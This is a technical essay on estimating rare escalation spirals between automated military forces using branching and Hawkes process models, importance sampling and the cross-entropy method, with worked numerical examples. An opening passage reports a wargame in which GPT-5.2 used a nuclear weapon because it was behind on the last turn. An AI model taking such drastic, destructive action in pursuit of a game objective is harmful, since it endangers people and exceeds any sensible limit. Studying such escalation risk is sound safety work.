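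The escalation counts from these games also include some events that aren't spirals. In Payne's contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon because it was behind on territory on the last turn. A counterfactual run without the opponent's automatic replies might well have ended the same way, because the deadline would still have applied. Other results look more like a chain of provocation. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and otherwise stayed at its own level or went higher. But staying at the same level doesn't prove that the opponent was provoked, since it may have planned to do that anyway.

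*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The players used different autonomy settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. This is the mechanism behind a flash war, but the report's takeaways give no rate of escalation. One escalation in one game is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any probability above 2.5%.

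Another RAND project, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), adapted a commercial tabletop wargame to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. The game simulated fighting between companies, which are small army units. Its aim was to see how well the vehicles would perform, not whether two forces that aren't yet at war would end up in a battle by accident.

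League and Dawson's third version may be the most relevant of their three. Automated weapons normally have an explicit objective, such as protecting a ship or destroying any launcher that fires. If explicit objectives make automated players escalate, weapons could be more prone to escalation than a language model that chooses its own objectives. A narrow defensive objective could also have the opposite effect. Nobody appears to have tested this.

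No rare-event estimates for two armed autonomous forces appear to have been published, but militaries may have made some in secret, and League and Dawson discuss running classified wargames. In public, the belief that well-built weapons would rarely enter an escalation spiral rests on how their developers want them to behave and on a few incidents, such as the Patriot shootings in 2003. A team with a working simulation could begin to check this belief with 300 ordinary runs. If no spiral occurs, the probability of one in a given run is probably below 1.2%, and the team will need a rare-event method to find out how far below.

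## When does a chain of return fire die out, and when does it run away?

Rare-event methods are easiest to judge on a problem with an exact answer, such as a simple model of return fire between two forces. The model also shows why neither side can tell whether spirals are likely by examining only its own weapons.

### Replies that provoke replies

Forces A and B face each other as before. A run starts with one engagement, such as A's accidental shot at one of B's drones. Each engagement by B provokes a random number of replies from A, with a mean *a* that depends on A's policy. Each engagement by A provokes a random number of replies from B, with a mean *b* that depends on B's policy. Every reply provokes further replies in the same way, independently of all the others.

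The number of replies to an engagement follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events. With mean *m*, the probability of exactly *k* replies is e^(−*m*)*m*^*k*/*k*!. If *m* is 0.5, an engagement provokes no reply 61% of the time, one reply 30% of the time, and two or more 9% of the time.

The offspring matrix lists the mean number of engagements by each side that one engagement directly provokes.

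| | Engagements by A | Engagements by B |
|---|---|---|
| Provoked by one engagement by A | 0 | *b* |
| Provoked by one engagement by B | *a* | 0 |

The zeros mean that a side's fire never provokes more fire from the same side. The branching ratio is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, which here is the factor by which engagements grow from one round of replies to the next when each side's share of them stays the same. Suppose a round contains *x* engagements by A and *y* by B. On average, the next round contains *ay* by A and *bx* by B. The shares stay the same and both numbers grow by a factor *r* if *ay* = *rx* and *bx* = *ry*. Multiplying these equations gives *ab* = *r*², so the branching ratio is √(*ab*).

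If *ab* is below one, the mean number of engagements per round shrinks by the factor *ab* every two rounds. The chance that a round contains any engagement can't exceed that mean, so it also falls towards zero, and the chain is certain to die out. If *ab* is above one, the mean grows without limit and some chains never end.

Suppose A's policy produces two replies on average to every engagement by B, so *a* = 2. If *b* = 0.4, the branching ratio is √0.8, or about 0.89, and every chain dies out. The average chain has seven engagements if A fires first and 15 if B does. If *b* = 0.6, the branching ratio is √1.2, or about 1.10, and a chain can run away. The chance that it never ends is 12% if A fires first and 21% if B does.

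A's system is the same in both cases, so A's engineers could measure *a* perfectly and still not know which case they were in. That depends on whether *b* is above or below 0.5. B has the same problem, and a software update on either side could move the pair across the threshold without the other side knowing. Caution on one side doesn't guarantee that every chain will die out. If A replies only 0.9 times on average but B replies 1.2 times, the product is 1.08 and some chains never end. The pair would be stable if both sides kept their means below one, but each would have to trust or verify the other's figure.

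### The probability of 50 engagements

Spirals are rare if *a* = *b* = 0.5 and a spiral is any chain of 50 or more engagements. For simplicity, we assume the horizon is long enough for every chain to finish. Both sides reply at the same rate, so it no longer matters who fires first, and the total number of engagements depends only on the common mean, *m* = 0.5.

A chain with *n* engagements contains *n* − 1 replies, because every engagement except the first is a reply. Together, *n* engagements provoke a Poisson number of replies with mean *mn*, so the probability that they provoke exactly *n* − 1 is e^(−*mn*)(*mn*)^(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1)!. This is too high, because it includes cases in which the chain would have stopped early. If the first engagement provokes nothing, for example, the later ones never happen. A counting argument shows that for any sequence of *n* reply counts that adds up to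 *n* − 1, exactly one of its *n* rotations keeps the chain going to the end. Dividing by *n* gives the Borel distribution:

P(*N* = *n*) = e^(−*mn*)(*mn*)^(*n* − 1)/*n*!

*Super-linear scaling of offsprings at criticality in branching processes* (Saichev and Sornette, 2013) gives a general equation for the total size of such chains, which reduces to the same formula when the number of replies follows a Poisson distribution.

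The average chain is short. The first engagement provokes half a reply on average, which provokes a quarter of a reply, and so on, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … is 2. About 61% of runs end after the first shot, and only 1.4% reach ten engagements. Adding up the formula for every *n* from 50 upwards gives

*p* = P(*N* ≥ 50) ≈ 7.27 × 10⁻⁷

This probability is about 7.3 in 10 million, or one run in 1.4 million. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 140 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. Importance sampling could instead simulate the same two forces with larger values of *a* and *b* and correct for the change.

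The probability of a spiral is very sensitive to the two means. If both were 0.6 instead of 0.5, a spiral would be nearly 80 times as likely. An analyst who measured *a* and *b* slightly wrong could therefore get a precise estimate that is far from the true probability.

### The change at a branching ratio of one

The same formula works for any pair in which both sides have the same mean, which is then also the branching ratio.

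| Branching ratio | 10 or more engagements | 50 or more | 100 or more | Never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 57 billion | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18.6% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0 |
| 1 | 25.8% | 11.3% | 8.0% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 40.7% | 32.4% | 31.6% | 31.4% |

When the branching ratio *m* is below one, large chains are exponentially rare. For chains that are already long, each additional engagement multiplies the probability by roughly *m*e^(1 − *m*), which is 0.82 when *m* = 0.5. Raising the size threshold by 50 engagements therefore multiplies the probability by about 0.82^50. When *m* = 0.9, the factor per engagement is 0.995, so the probability falls much more slowly, even though every chain still ends.

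At exactly one, the factor is also one and the exponential decline disappears. The probability of reaching *n* engagements then falls roughly as 1/√*n*, so a threshold 100 times higher makes the event only ten times rarer. Every chain still dies out, but the average size is infinite. Saichev and Sornette point out that a few extremely rare, enormous chains control this average, so it is a poor guide to the size of a typical chain. If a team simulated a pair close to this point, the mean number of engagements could differ greatly between two equally large batches.

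When the branching ratio *m* is above one, the probability of reaching a threshold can't fall below *f*, the chance that a chain never ends, however high the threshold is. A chain ends only if none of its first replies starts an endless chain of its own, so *f* = 1 − e^(−*mf*). For *m* = 1.2, *f* is 31.4%. A pair with this ratio doesn't need a rare-event method, since about 220 ordinary runs would measure *f* with a relative error of 10%, as long as the program stops each run at some large size. The methods in the following sections are for pairs with a branching ratio below one, where a batch of runs normally contains no escalation spirals.

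### Adding time

So far the model has no clock, but a spiral must reach its threshold before people can intervene. The usual way to add time is a Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in 1971. It is a random sequence of events in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. Soliman, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *The Multivariate Community Hawkes Model for Dependent Relational Events in Continuous-time Networks*, give a general formula for several types of event. With two sides that provoke only each other, it becomes

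λ_A(*t*) = ν_A + *a* Σ *g*(*t* − *s*), summed over B's engagements at times *s* before *t*

λ_B(*t*) = ν_B + *b* Σ *g*(*t* − *s*), summed over A's engagements at times *s* before *t*

Here λ_A(*t*) is A's rate of fire at time *t*, given everything that has happened so far. The background rate ν_A covers engagements that B didn't provoke, such as shots at false tracks. The function *g* describes how the effect of an incoming shot on the rate of return fire fades over time, and it integrates to one. A common choice is *g*(*u*) = βe^(−β*u*), which gives an average reply delay of 1/β.

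In 1974 Hawkes and David Oakes showed that this process is also a branching process. As Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, some events arrive from outside, and each event produces offspring independently of the others. The mean number of offspring is the area under the event's contribution to the rate, which here is *a* or *b*. The number of replies is therefore Poisson, with the same offspring matrix as before. If a single engagement starts the run and the background rates are zero afterwards, the total number of engagements has the same distribution as in the model without a clock. A finite horizon can only lower the 7.3 in 10 million, because some chains may not reach 50 engagements in time.

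The delay matters most when the branching ratio is above one. With *a* = 2, *b* = 0.6 and an average delay of ten seconds, the mean rate of fire eventually doubles every 73 seconds. If replies take ten minutes on average, the branching ratio is the same but the rate doubles every 73 minutes, which gives the duty officers a much better chance of stopping the exchange. Two governments could therefore reduce the risk by slowing their replies, even without making their policies less likely to reply.

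### What fitting the model to real conflicts has shown

Researchers have fitted Hawkes processes to many kinds of political violence, though apparently not to fire between automated forces. *Flexible multivariate spatio-temporal Hawkes process models of terrorism* (2022) lists earlier applications, including one to bomb attacks in Northern Ireland during the Troubles. Such work shows how to estimate an offspring matrix from a record of events, but its estimates are for attacks that people plan over days or weeks.

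*Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* (2025) gives the clearest two-type example, using terror attacks on both sides of the Afghanistan–Pakistan border from January 2018 to June 2021. Each attack in Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province triggered an estimated 0.438 attacks in the Afghan provinces of Kabul and Nangarhar, and each attack there triggered 0.147 in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Each attack also triggered further attacks on its own side of the border, an estimated 0.238 on the Afghan side and 0.08 on the Pakistani side. The branching ratio of the full matrix is 0.42. With only the two cross-border entries, it would be √(0.438 × 0.147), or about 0.25, so the return-fire model could leave out a substantial part of the risk by setting the diagonal entries to zero.

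The two event types here are regions, though, not opposing forces. The larger cross-border estimate is also uncertain (standard error 0.172), and the cross-border effects took about a month on average.

Soliman and colleagues modelled 5,117 threats, displays and uses of force among 147 states. They estimated the strength of several effects for different groups of states. The strongest were a state repeating its action against the same target, at up to about 0.9, and the target responding in kind, at up to about 0.7. These two maxima may come from different groups, so an analyst shouldn't combine them in one matrix. Soliman and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and simulations from their fitted model reproduced the patterns in the dispute data poorly. Most of those patterns came from a few major conflicts in 1999 and 2000. Because the model misses the largest conflicts, it is a weak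 basis for estimating the probability of a spiral.

A forecast for South Asia partly failed for a related reason. Browning, Patten and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events*, fitted Hawkes models to weekly counts of events from protests to battles, then predicted the first three months of 2015. The models usually did well but missed a surge of violence in Bangladesh during a political crisis. The preceding year had been quiet, so there were few recent events to raise the predicted rate. Values of *a* and *b* estimated in calm conditions could fail the same way in a crisis.

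Evidence also suggests that two sides in a violent conflict need not provoke each other's attacks equally. Jaeger and Paserman (2008), in *The Cycle of Violence?*, used a different statistical model to analyse daily deaths in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict between September 2000 and January 2005. They found that past Palestinian violence helped to predict Israeli violence, but not the reverse, and they found no evidence of a predictable tit-for-tat cycle. If either cross term in an offspring matrix were zero, *ab* would also be zero, and retaliation alone could produce at most one round of replies. However, daily deaths are a coarse measure, and failing to detect a response doesn't prove that there is none.

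Real conflicts also have heavier tails than a pair of forces with a branching ratio of 0.5. *A scaling theory of armed conflict avalanches* (Lee, Daniels and colleagues, 2020) groups battles in Africa that occurred close together in space and time. The numbers of reported events and deaths per group both had power-law tails, as chain sizes do at a branching ratio of one. The interstate wars that Clauset and colleagues studied look even closer to that case, with an exponent of −0.53, compared with −0.5 at a branching ratio of one. These results don't show that wars have a branching ratio near one, because deaths aren't engagements and the model that Lee and colleagues use to explain their data includes large differences in intensity between conflicts, which can also produce heavy tails.

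Even the time scale would need new data. *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026) finds that past violence in a city best predicts violence over the next two weeks if its influence halves about every 13 days. The paper uses a Hawkes-style index and does not fit a full branching model. Two air-defence systems would exchange fire within minutes or seconds. For simulated forces, the analyst can estimate *a* and *b* directly by counting the replies each engagement provokes.

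### What the model leaves out

Ammunition limits the size of any real chain, because a force that has fired its last missile can't reply. A branching ratio above one therefore means that the exchange tends to grow until one side runs out of weapons or targets, or until people stop it. A hard cap on engagements would deliberately impose a similar limit. Ammunition matters less to the 7.3 in 10 million probability, as long as the two sides together have enough for 50 engagements.

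The model also assumes that *a* and *b* stay fixed. A learned policy might treat each loss as further evidence of a real attack and reply more readily, so *a* would rise as the chain grew. Long chains would then be more likely than the Borel formula predicts. A policy that learned to recognise false alarms would have the opposite effect.

Deliberate restraint is harder to represent, because an engagement in a standard Hawkes process can only raise the rate of fire, whereas a commander or a well-designed policy might respond to a strike by holding fire. *Modeling Animal Communication Using Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (2026) adds a factor that lets one event suppress others, but warns that excitation and inhibition are difficult to tell apart when both are strong. It therefore lets each type of event either excite or inhibit another type, but not both, which would poorly fit a force whose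 batteries shoot back automatically while its officers try to stop them. A record of little return fire could come from two policies that rarely provoke each other, or from two aggressive policies that people were barely holding back.

Shared causes may be the most dangerous omission. If a jammer puts false tracks on both sides' screens, both may fire at once, and a fitted model could wrongly treat one side's shots as replies to the other's. The counterfactual run would reveal the error, because the shots would still occur with replies disabled. But a shared cause can also make real replies more likely for both sides at once. Suppose that in one encounter out of 1,000, jamming raises both *a* and *b* from 0.5 to 0.9. The average number of replies hardly changes, but 4.3% of the jammed encounters become spirals. This adds about 43 spirals per million encounters, roughly 60 times the original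 probability.

Replies from batteries on the same side can also share a cause. Suppose each side has ten batteries that run the same software and always react together. An engagement provokes no reply 95% of the time and ten replies the other 5%. The branching ratio is still 0.5 and the average chain still has two engagements, but a spiral now occurs in about one run in 250, more than 5,000 times as often as with independent replies.

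## How does importance sampling make spirals common and then correct for it?

In the small model of return fire, naive Monte Carlo needs about 140 million runs to estimate the probability of 50 engagements with a relative error of 10%. Importance sampling, which changes the odds and then corrects for the change, needs only about 12,000 runs if the odds are chosen well. If they are chosen badly, it can need more runs than naive Monte Carlo, or produce an estimate that looks precise but is 60 times too low.

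### Weighting each run

Let *x* stand for all the random inputs of one run: false tracks, sensor errors, delays, hits and misses. The scenario distribution gives each *x* a probability *f*(*x*), and the probability of a spiral, *p*, is the sum of *f*(*x*) over every *x* that leads to one. The analyst draws the runs from a proposal distribution *g*(*x*) instead. A run that contains a spiral scores its importance weight,

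*w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)

and any other run scores zero. The estimate is the average score over *n* runs.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The proposal produces a given spiral *x* with probability *g*(*x*), and that spiral scores *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), so it adds *g*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) to the expected score. Summing over all spirals gives *p*, whatever the proposal was.

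The proof requires that every *x* that leads to a spiral and has some probability under the scenario distribution also has some probability under the proposal. If some spirals need radar jamming and the proposal never draws jamming, the estimate will converge to *p* minus the probability of those spirals, no matter how many runs are added. The proposal can leave out inputs that can't lead to a spiral, but in a complicated system we may not know which inputs those are. Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues (2017) face this problem with power stations in *On the Optimal Importance Process for Piecewise Deterministic Markov Process*, and their practical solution is a proposal that still allows every random change the original distribution allows.

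How precise the estimate is depends on the average squared score, *M*, which is the sum of *f*(*x*)*w*(*x*) over all spirals. The relative error is

√((*M*/*p*² − 1)/*n*)

In naive Monte Carlo every weight is one, so *M* = *p* and the formula is the same as before. For any other proposal, *M*/*p* is the average weight of the spirals that would occur under the original odds. If that average is 1/10,000, the analyst needs roughly 10,000 times fewer runs than with naive Monte Carlo. If it is above one, the analyst needs more runs than with naive Monte Carlo.

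In theory, a perfect proposal gives each spiral the probability *f*(*x*)/*p* and everything else zero. Every run is then a spiral with a weight of exactly *p*, so a single run gives the right answer with no error. But the formula contains *p*, the number the analyst is looking for, and drawing from it requires knowing in advance which inputs lead to spirals. Chraibi and colleagues therefore use it only as a guide. It implies that a good proposal draws spirals in their original proportions. Most should be ordinary spirals that barely reach the threshold, because those make up most of *p*.

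### What the analyst may change

A simulation draws its inputs one after another, so the program can build up the weight as it goes:

*w* = [*f*(*x*₁)/*g*(*x*₁)] × [*f*(*x*₂ | *x*₁)/*g*(*x*₂ | *x*₁)] × …

Each ratio divides the probability of a draw under the original distribution by its probability under the proposal, given everything that has happened so far in the run. When the proposal raises the probability of a false track from one in 1,000 to one in two, a run with a false track gets a factor of 0.002, and a run without one gets 0.999/0.5, or 1.998. If the proposal also raises the probability of a slow supervisor from one in ten to one in two, a run with a slow supervisor gets a further factor of 0.2. A spiral that involved both would count as 0.0004 of a spiral. Any draw that the analyst leaves unchanged has a ratio of one, so it doesn't affect the run's weight.

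Chraibi and colleagues work out which changes are legitimate for a system whose physics is deterministic between random jumps. Their example is a heated room with three heaters, which fails when its temperature falls below zero. The analyst can make heaters break more often, make repairs slower, or raise the 1% chance that a heater fails when the thermostat switches it on. The analyst can't change the physics of heat loss or the temperatures at which the thermostat acts. A run with a different thermostat setting could never occur in the original room, so it can't be used to estimate how often that room freezes.

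For two automated forces, the analyst may change sensor noise, missed and false detections, communication delays, human reaction times, starting positions and whether shots hit, but must keep the policies' rules fixed. If B's rule never allows it to fire on a tanker, a run in which it does has probability zero under the original distribution and therefore a weight of zero.

If a policy makes random choices, the analyst may change their odds too, as long as the simulation can report the original probability of each choice. For example, a policy that fires one time in 100 can be made to fire half the time in the simulation. Each shot then multiplies the run's weight by 0.02. The weighted estimate still applies to the original policy.

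### Fifty engagements in 12,000 runs

In the running model, the analyst can raise the mean number of replies on both sides from 0.5 to 0.9. That looks like changing the policies, but the number of replies is a random draw, and the weights restore the original mean. When an engagement provokes *k* replies, the ratio of the two Poisson probabilities is e^(0.4)(0.5/0.9)^*k*. A chain of *N* engagements involves *N* of these draws and *N* − 1 replies in total, so its weight is

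*w* = e^(0.4*N*) × (0.5/0.9)^(*N* − 1)

A spiral of exactly 50 engagements counts as 0.00015 of a spiral, and one of 100 counts as about 0.000000013. Each additional engagement multiplies a spiral's weight by 0.83.

Statisticians call this change exponential tilting. It multiplies the probability of each value *k* by e^(θ*k*) and rescales the results to sum to one. Tilting a Poisson distribution gives another Poisson distribution with its mean multiplied by e^θ, here 1.8. Tilting suits this model because the weight depends only on the chain's length. Among chains of a given length, such as 60 engagements, the proposal produces every pattern of shots and replies in its original proportion, so only the mix of lengths needs correcting.

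With a mean of 0.9, about 4.3% of runs become spirals. *M*/*p*² is 122, so a relative error of 10% takes about 12,100 runs. The tilted chains average ten engagements instead of two, so computation falls by a smaller factor than the number of runs. Importance sampling still reduces the number of simulated engagements by a factor of about 2,300, from about 275 million with naive Monte Carlo to about 121,000.

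Those 12,100 runs contain about 520 spirals with very unequal weights. The usual way to account for this is to compute the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 100, so the 520 spirals give about the same precision as 100 equally weighted spirals from naive Monte Carlo.

The program can reduce the number of runs further by stopping each spiral early. It takes the engagements in order, draws the replies to each, and stops at the 50th engagement, because the run is then a spiral whatever happens next. The weight covers only the draws made so far. Stopping early reduces the number of runs from 12,100 to about 7,600. It also allows a mean of one or more replies per engagement, since the program no longer has to wait for a chain that might never end.

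| Mean replies in the proposal | Runs that become spirals | Runs needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (naive) | 0.00007% | 140 million |
| 0.7 | 0.12% | 115,000 |
| 0.9 | 4.3% | 7,600 |
| 1.0 | 11% | 5,500 |
| 1.2 | 32% | 12,000 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 480,000 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 15 billion |

The last row is about 100 times worse than naive Monte Carlo, even though four out of five runs contain a spiral. Under the original odds, a typical spiral only just reaches the threshold, so its first 49 engagements provoke barely more than 49 replies. With a mean of two replies per engagement, they provoke about 98. The proposal therefore produces many enormous spirals, which have almost no weight, and hardly ever the kind that is typical under the original odds, which can have a weight above 200. A batch of 10,000 runs would typically give an estimate tens of thousands of times too low.

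*Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (2020) warns against the common belief that a proposal is good if it makes the rare event typical. With the best mean in the table, only 11% of runs become spirals. Aiming too low is safer than aiming too high in this model, since any mean between 0.5 and 1 beats naive Monte Carlo. Analysts can't calculate such a table for most simulations. Because good proposals are hard to construct in practice, *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) studies how the estimates behave when the proposal isn't the best one.

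### Results for Hawkes processes

The closest published tests use Hawkes processes, the continuous-time version of the return-fire model. Gao and Zhu (2019), in *Precise deviations for Hawkes processes*, simulate one type of event, where each event provokes half an event on average. They multiply the whole rate of events by a constant, chosen so that the rare total number of events becomes typical. Raising the running model's means from 0.5 to 0.9 is the same kind of change, with a constant of 1.8. The weight needs an extra term when there is a deadline, because events shortly before it have had little time to provoke others.

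In Gao and Zhu's most extreme case, a process that averages about 100 events produces at least 250. Importance sampling puts the probability at 2.14 in 100 million, and an approximation formula gives 2.22. When the influence of each event fades more slowly, the two estimates are 1.28 and 1.53, about 20% apart. The formula is more accurate over long periods and can fail badly over short ones, sometimes giving a negative probability. Gao and Zhu don't report run counts or error bars, so their results don't show how much computing the method saved.

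Karim, Laeven and Mandjes (2023), in *Compound Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, report run counts for two types of event that provoke each other. In their insurance example, each event brings a claim of random size, and the rare event is ruin, when claims exceed premiums by more than the insurer's reserve. This resembles a spiral whose severity is measured in losses. Its branching ratio works out at 0.42. The proposal distribution raises the event rates and favours larger claims, so that ruin becomes certain. They ran both importance sampling and plain simulation to a relative error of 5%.

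| Probability of ruin | Naive runs | Importance-sampling runs | Speed-up in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 807 | 150 | 0.46 |
| 0.027 | 14,012 | 267 | 1.4 |
| 0.00065 | 747,083 | 401 | 143 |
| 0.0000000047 | not feasible | 595 | about 12 billion (extrapolated) |

When ruin is common, importance sampling takes about twice as long as naive Monte Carlo because each weighted run takes longer. Its advantage grows quickly as ruin becomes rarer. The number of runs needed hardly rises because the weight has an upper limit that shrinks at about the same rate as the probability of ruin.

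An insurer's ruin has no deadline in this test, unlike a spiral. Karim and colleagues also test an event with a fixed time, in which the totals of both types must be high at once. Estimating its probability of 0.0017 with importance sampling took 3,818 runs, more than the ruin test but far fewer than the 205,934 that naive Monte Carlo needed.

An analyst may also want to study chains that last a long time, such as exchanges still going when a supervisor's order arrives. Chen (2020), in *Perfect Sampling of Hawkes Processes and Queues with Hawkes Arrivals*, needs long-lasting chains to simulate queues. An earlier algorithm generated chains and discarded them until one lasted long enough, and Chen proves that it needs infinitely many attempts on average. Tilting a chain's duration directly is difficult, so Chen tilts the sum of all its reply delays, which is never smaller than the duration.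 The new algorithm finishes in a finite time on average.

### Two routes to the same event

All of these proposals push the simulation in one direction, which can make the estimate very unreliable if a spiral can happen in more than one way. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) proved that some proposals recommended by the standard theory have a variance that falls more slowly than that of naive Monte Carlo as the event becomes rarer, or that grows, or is even infinite. Their examples typically have a likely route to the event and a less likely one that the standard theory ignores.

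A radar error gives a simple example of the same kind. Suppose a battery fires on an airliner if its speed reading is at least five standard deviations too high or six too low, and the errors follow a normal distribution. High readings account for 99.7% of the probability of firing, so the analyst shifts the average error up by five standard deviations. Half the runs then produce a reading high enough to make the battery fire, and about 570 runs seem to give a relative error of 10%. But a reading low enough to make it fire, if one ever appeared, would have a weight of at least 3 × 10¹⁸. Such weights make the true variance far larger than that of naive Monte Carlo.

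In practice no low reading would appear, and the estimate would be almost right because low readings account for very little of the probability. If the lower threshold were also five standard deviations away, they would account for half of it. The same 570 runs would then give half the true probability, still with an apparent relative error of 10%.

The error can be much larger in the running model. In the earlier example, jamming raises both means to 0.9 in one encounter out of 1,000. Jammed encounters cause nearly all the spirals, and the true probability of a spiral is about 44 in a million. Suppose the analyst raises the mean to 0.9 in normal encounters, as before, but leaves the probability of jamming at one in 1,000. A batch of 12,100 runs then contains about 12 jammed encounters, which together produce only half a spiral on average.

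About 59% of these batches contain no jammed spiral. They give an estimate of about 0.73 in a million, which is about a sixtieth of the true value, with an apparent relative error of 10%. The method's true relative error is nearly 140%. If a batch contains a single jammed spiral, that spiral has a weight of one and raises the estimate to about twice the true value. An analyst who had seen several steady batches might dismiss that batch as a fluke.

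An analyst who knows about jamming can easily fix this by simulating it more often. If half the runs are jammed, each jammed spiral counts as 0.002 of a spiral, and about 4,400 runs give a true relative error of 10%. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (2007) uses a similar fix for the problem Glasserman and Wang raised, sampling from a mixture of several tilted distributions.

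Another option is to estimate each route separately. Karim and colleagues suggest this for cases where either of two totals may pass its limit, which would suit a spiral defined as heavy losses on either side. The analyst estimates the probability for A, the probability for B, and the probability that both happen. (The paper speaks of adding up all three, but the overlap has to be subtracted, since the first two already count it twice.)

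### Too many altered draws

A detailed simulation can make the weights too noisy to use even if there is only one route to a spiral. Suppose it tracks ten aircraft for 100 time steps, with one sensor error per aircraft per step, and the analyst shifts every error by a tenth of a standard deviation. If most of these errors don't affect whether a spiral occurs, their likelihood ratios only add noise to the weight. A thousand irrelevant shifts multiply the number of runs needed by e^10, about 22,000. With 20 aircraft and 200 steps, there are 4,000 shifts and the factor is e^40, more than 10¹⁷.

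The noise also tends to make estimates from small batches too low. With 1,000 shifted draws per run, the combined ratio averages one, but its median is 0.007. Half of the average comes from about one run in 1,300, and a batch of 500 runs has a two-in-three chance of containing none of those runs.

The analyst should change the odds of as few draws as possible, for example only the false track that starts the exchange and the supervisor's delay, and restore the original odds as soon as the run reaches the threshold. Identifying which draws matter is harder, but the cross-entropy method automates part of that search.

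### What the weights can reveal

Several checks require almost no extra computation. A low effective sample size, or a single run with a large share of the total weight, is a clear warning that the estimate may be unreliable. The average weight over all runs, with or without a spiral, should be close to one. These checks would usually detect the problem with the proposal that has a mean of two replies, because a handful of its runs would dominate the estimate. An average weight well below one would indicate the problem with shifting the thousand sensor errors.

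But the batches that miss the jammed spirals pass all of these checks. Their effective sample size is about 100, no run supplies more than about 2% of the total, and the average weight is close to one. The checks use only the runs that occurred, so they can't detect that a jammed spiral is missing. Dean and Dupuis (2007) write in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* that importance sampling can do much worse than ordinary Monte Carlo, and that its instability may not show up in the results until the analyst has generated massive amounts of data.

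If a tenth of the runs come from the original distribution and every weight is calculated against the resulting mixture, no weight can exceed ten. This rules out the infinite variances that Glasserman and Wang found, but it does not make jamming more common.

A batch of ordinary runs is a better test. In the jamming example, 100,000 of them would contain about four spirals, whereas the faulty estimate implies 0.07. Even one spiral would be good evidence that the proposal had missed a route to escalation. The test works only when the missed route is fairly common. If jamming occurred in one encounter out of 100,000, it would still cause more than a third of all spirals, but 100,000 ordinary runs would probably contain none. To find that route, the analyst would have to think of jamming in advance or use a method that searches for it.

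## How does the cross-entropy method choose what to sample, and what can it miss?

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal distribution by repeatedly running a batch of simulations, picking out the most severe runs, and changing the odds so that the next batch contains more runs like them. Reuven Rubinstein of the Technion in Israel introduced it, and *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, by Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, describes it as an adaptive form of importance sampling. On the return-fire model, it finds a nearly ideal proposal within 2,000 runs. But it adjusts the odds using only its own runs, so it can miss a whole route to a spiral, just as an analyst can.

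### Learning from the most severe runs

The analyst starts by choosing a parametric family, a set of distributions that differ only in a few adjustable numbers. For the return-fire model, the family is the Poisson distributions and the adjustable number is the mean number of replies, *v*. The method then works as follows:

1. Run a batch, using the original odds the first time.
2. Set an interim threshold that only the most severe fraction of the runs reaches. If this is higher than the real threshold *s*, use *s*.
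3. Give each run that reached the interim threshold its importance weight, and refit the family to those runs.
4. Repeat with the refitted odds until a refit has used the real threshold.
5. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and calculate the usual importance-sampling estimate.

The interim thresholds are necessary because a first batch of ordinary runs contains no spirals to learn from. *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) gives 1% to 20% as the usual range for the fraction of runs kept for each refit. With a smaller fraction, the method reaches the real threshold in fewer rounds, but each refit depends on fewer runs. The last batch has to be fresh because none of the earlier runs came from the final proposal.

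### Where the refit comes from

The method looks for the member of the family, *g*ᵥ, that is closest to the perfect proposal from the previous section, *g*\*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

D = Σ *g*\*(*x*) ln[*g*\*(*x*)/*g*ᵥ(*x*)]

Only the *g*ᵥ in the denominator depends on *v*, so minimising D means maximising Σ *g*\*(*x*) ln *g*ᵥ(*x*). (The cross-entropy is this sum with its sign reversed.) Since *g*\*(*x*) is *f*(*x*)/*p* for spirals and zero otherwise, and *p* is the same whatever *v* is, the analyst can drop *p* and maximise

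Σ *f*(*x*) ln *g*ᵥ(*x*), summed over all spirals

The method is usable because the unknown probability no longer appears. We can estimate the sum from a batch drawn from the current proposal, with each spiral contributing its importance weight *w* times ln *g*ᵥ(*x*).

In the return-fire model, a chain of *N* engagements contains *N* Poisson draws and *N* − 1 replies, so ln *g*ᵥ(*x*) equals −*vN* + (*N* − 1) ln *v* plus terms without *v*. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives

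*v* = Σ *w*(*N* − 1) / Σ *wN*

The new mean is the weighted number of replies in the selected runs divided by the weighted number of engagements. If the two sides have different means, each is computed separately, so A's new mean is the weighted number of replies by A divided by the weighted number of engagements by B. Corso and colleagues note that the refit also has an exact formula for other common families of distributions, including the normal and exponential.

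### Two rounds on the return-fire model

Suppose the analyst runs 1,000 chains with the original mean of 0.5 and keeps the most severe 1%. All the weights are one in this round. About 1% of chains reach 11 engagements, so the ten selected runs are typically chains of 11 or more. Such chains average 14 engagements, and so 13 replies, which makes the new mean 13/14, or 0.93. The mean rises this much even though none of the runs came close to a spiral.

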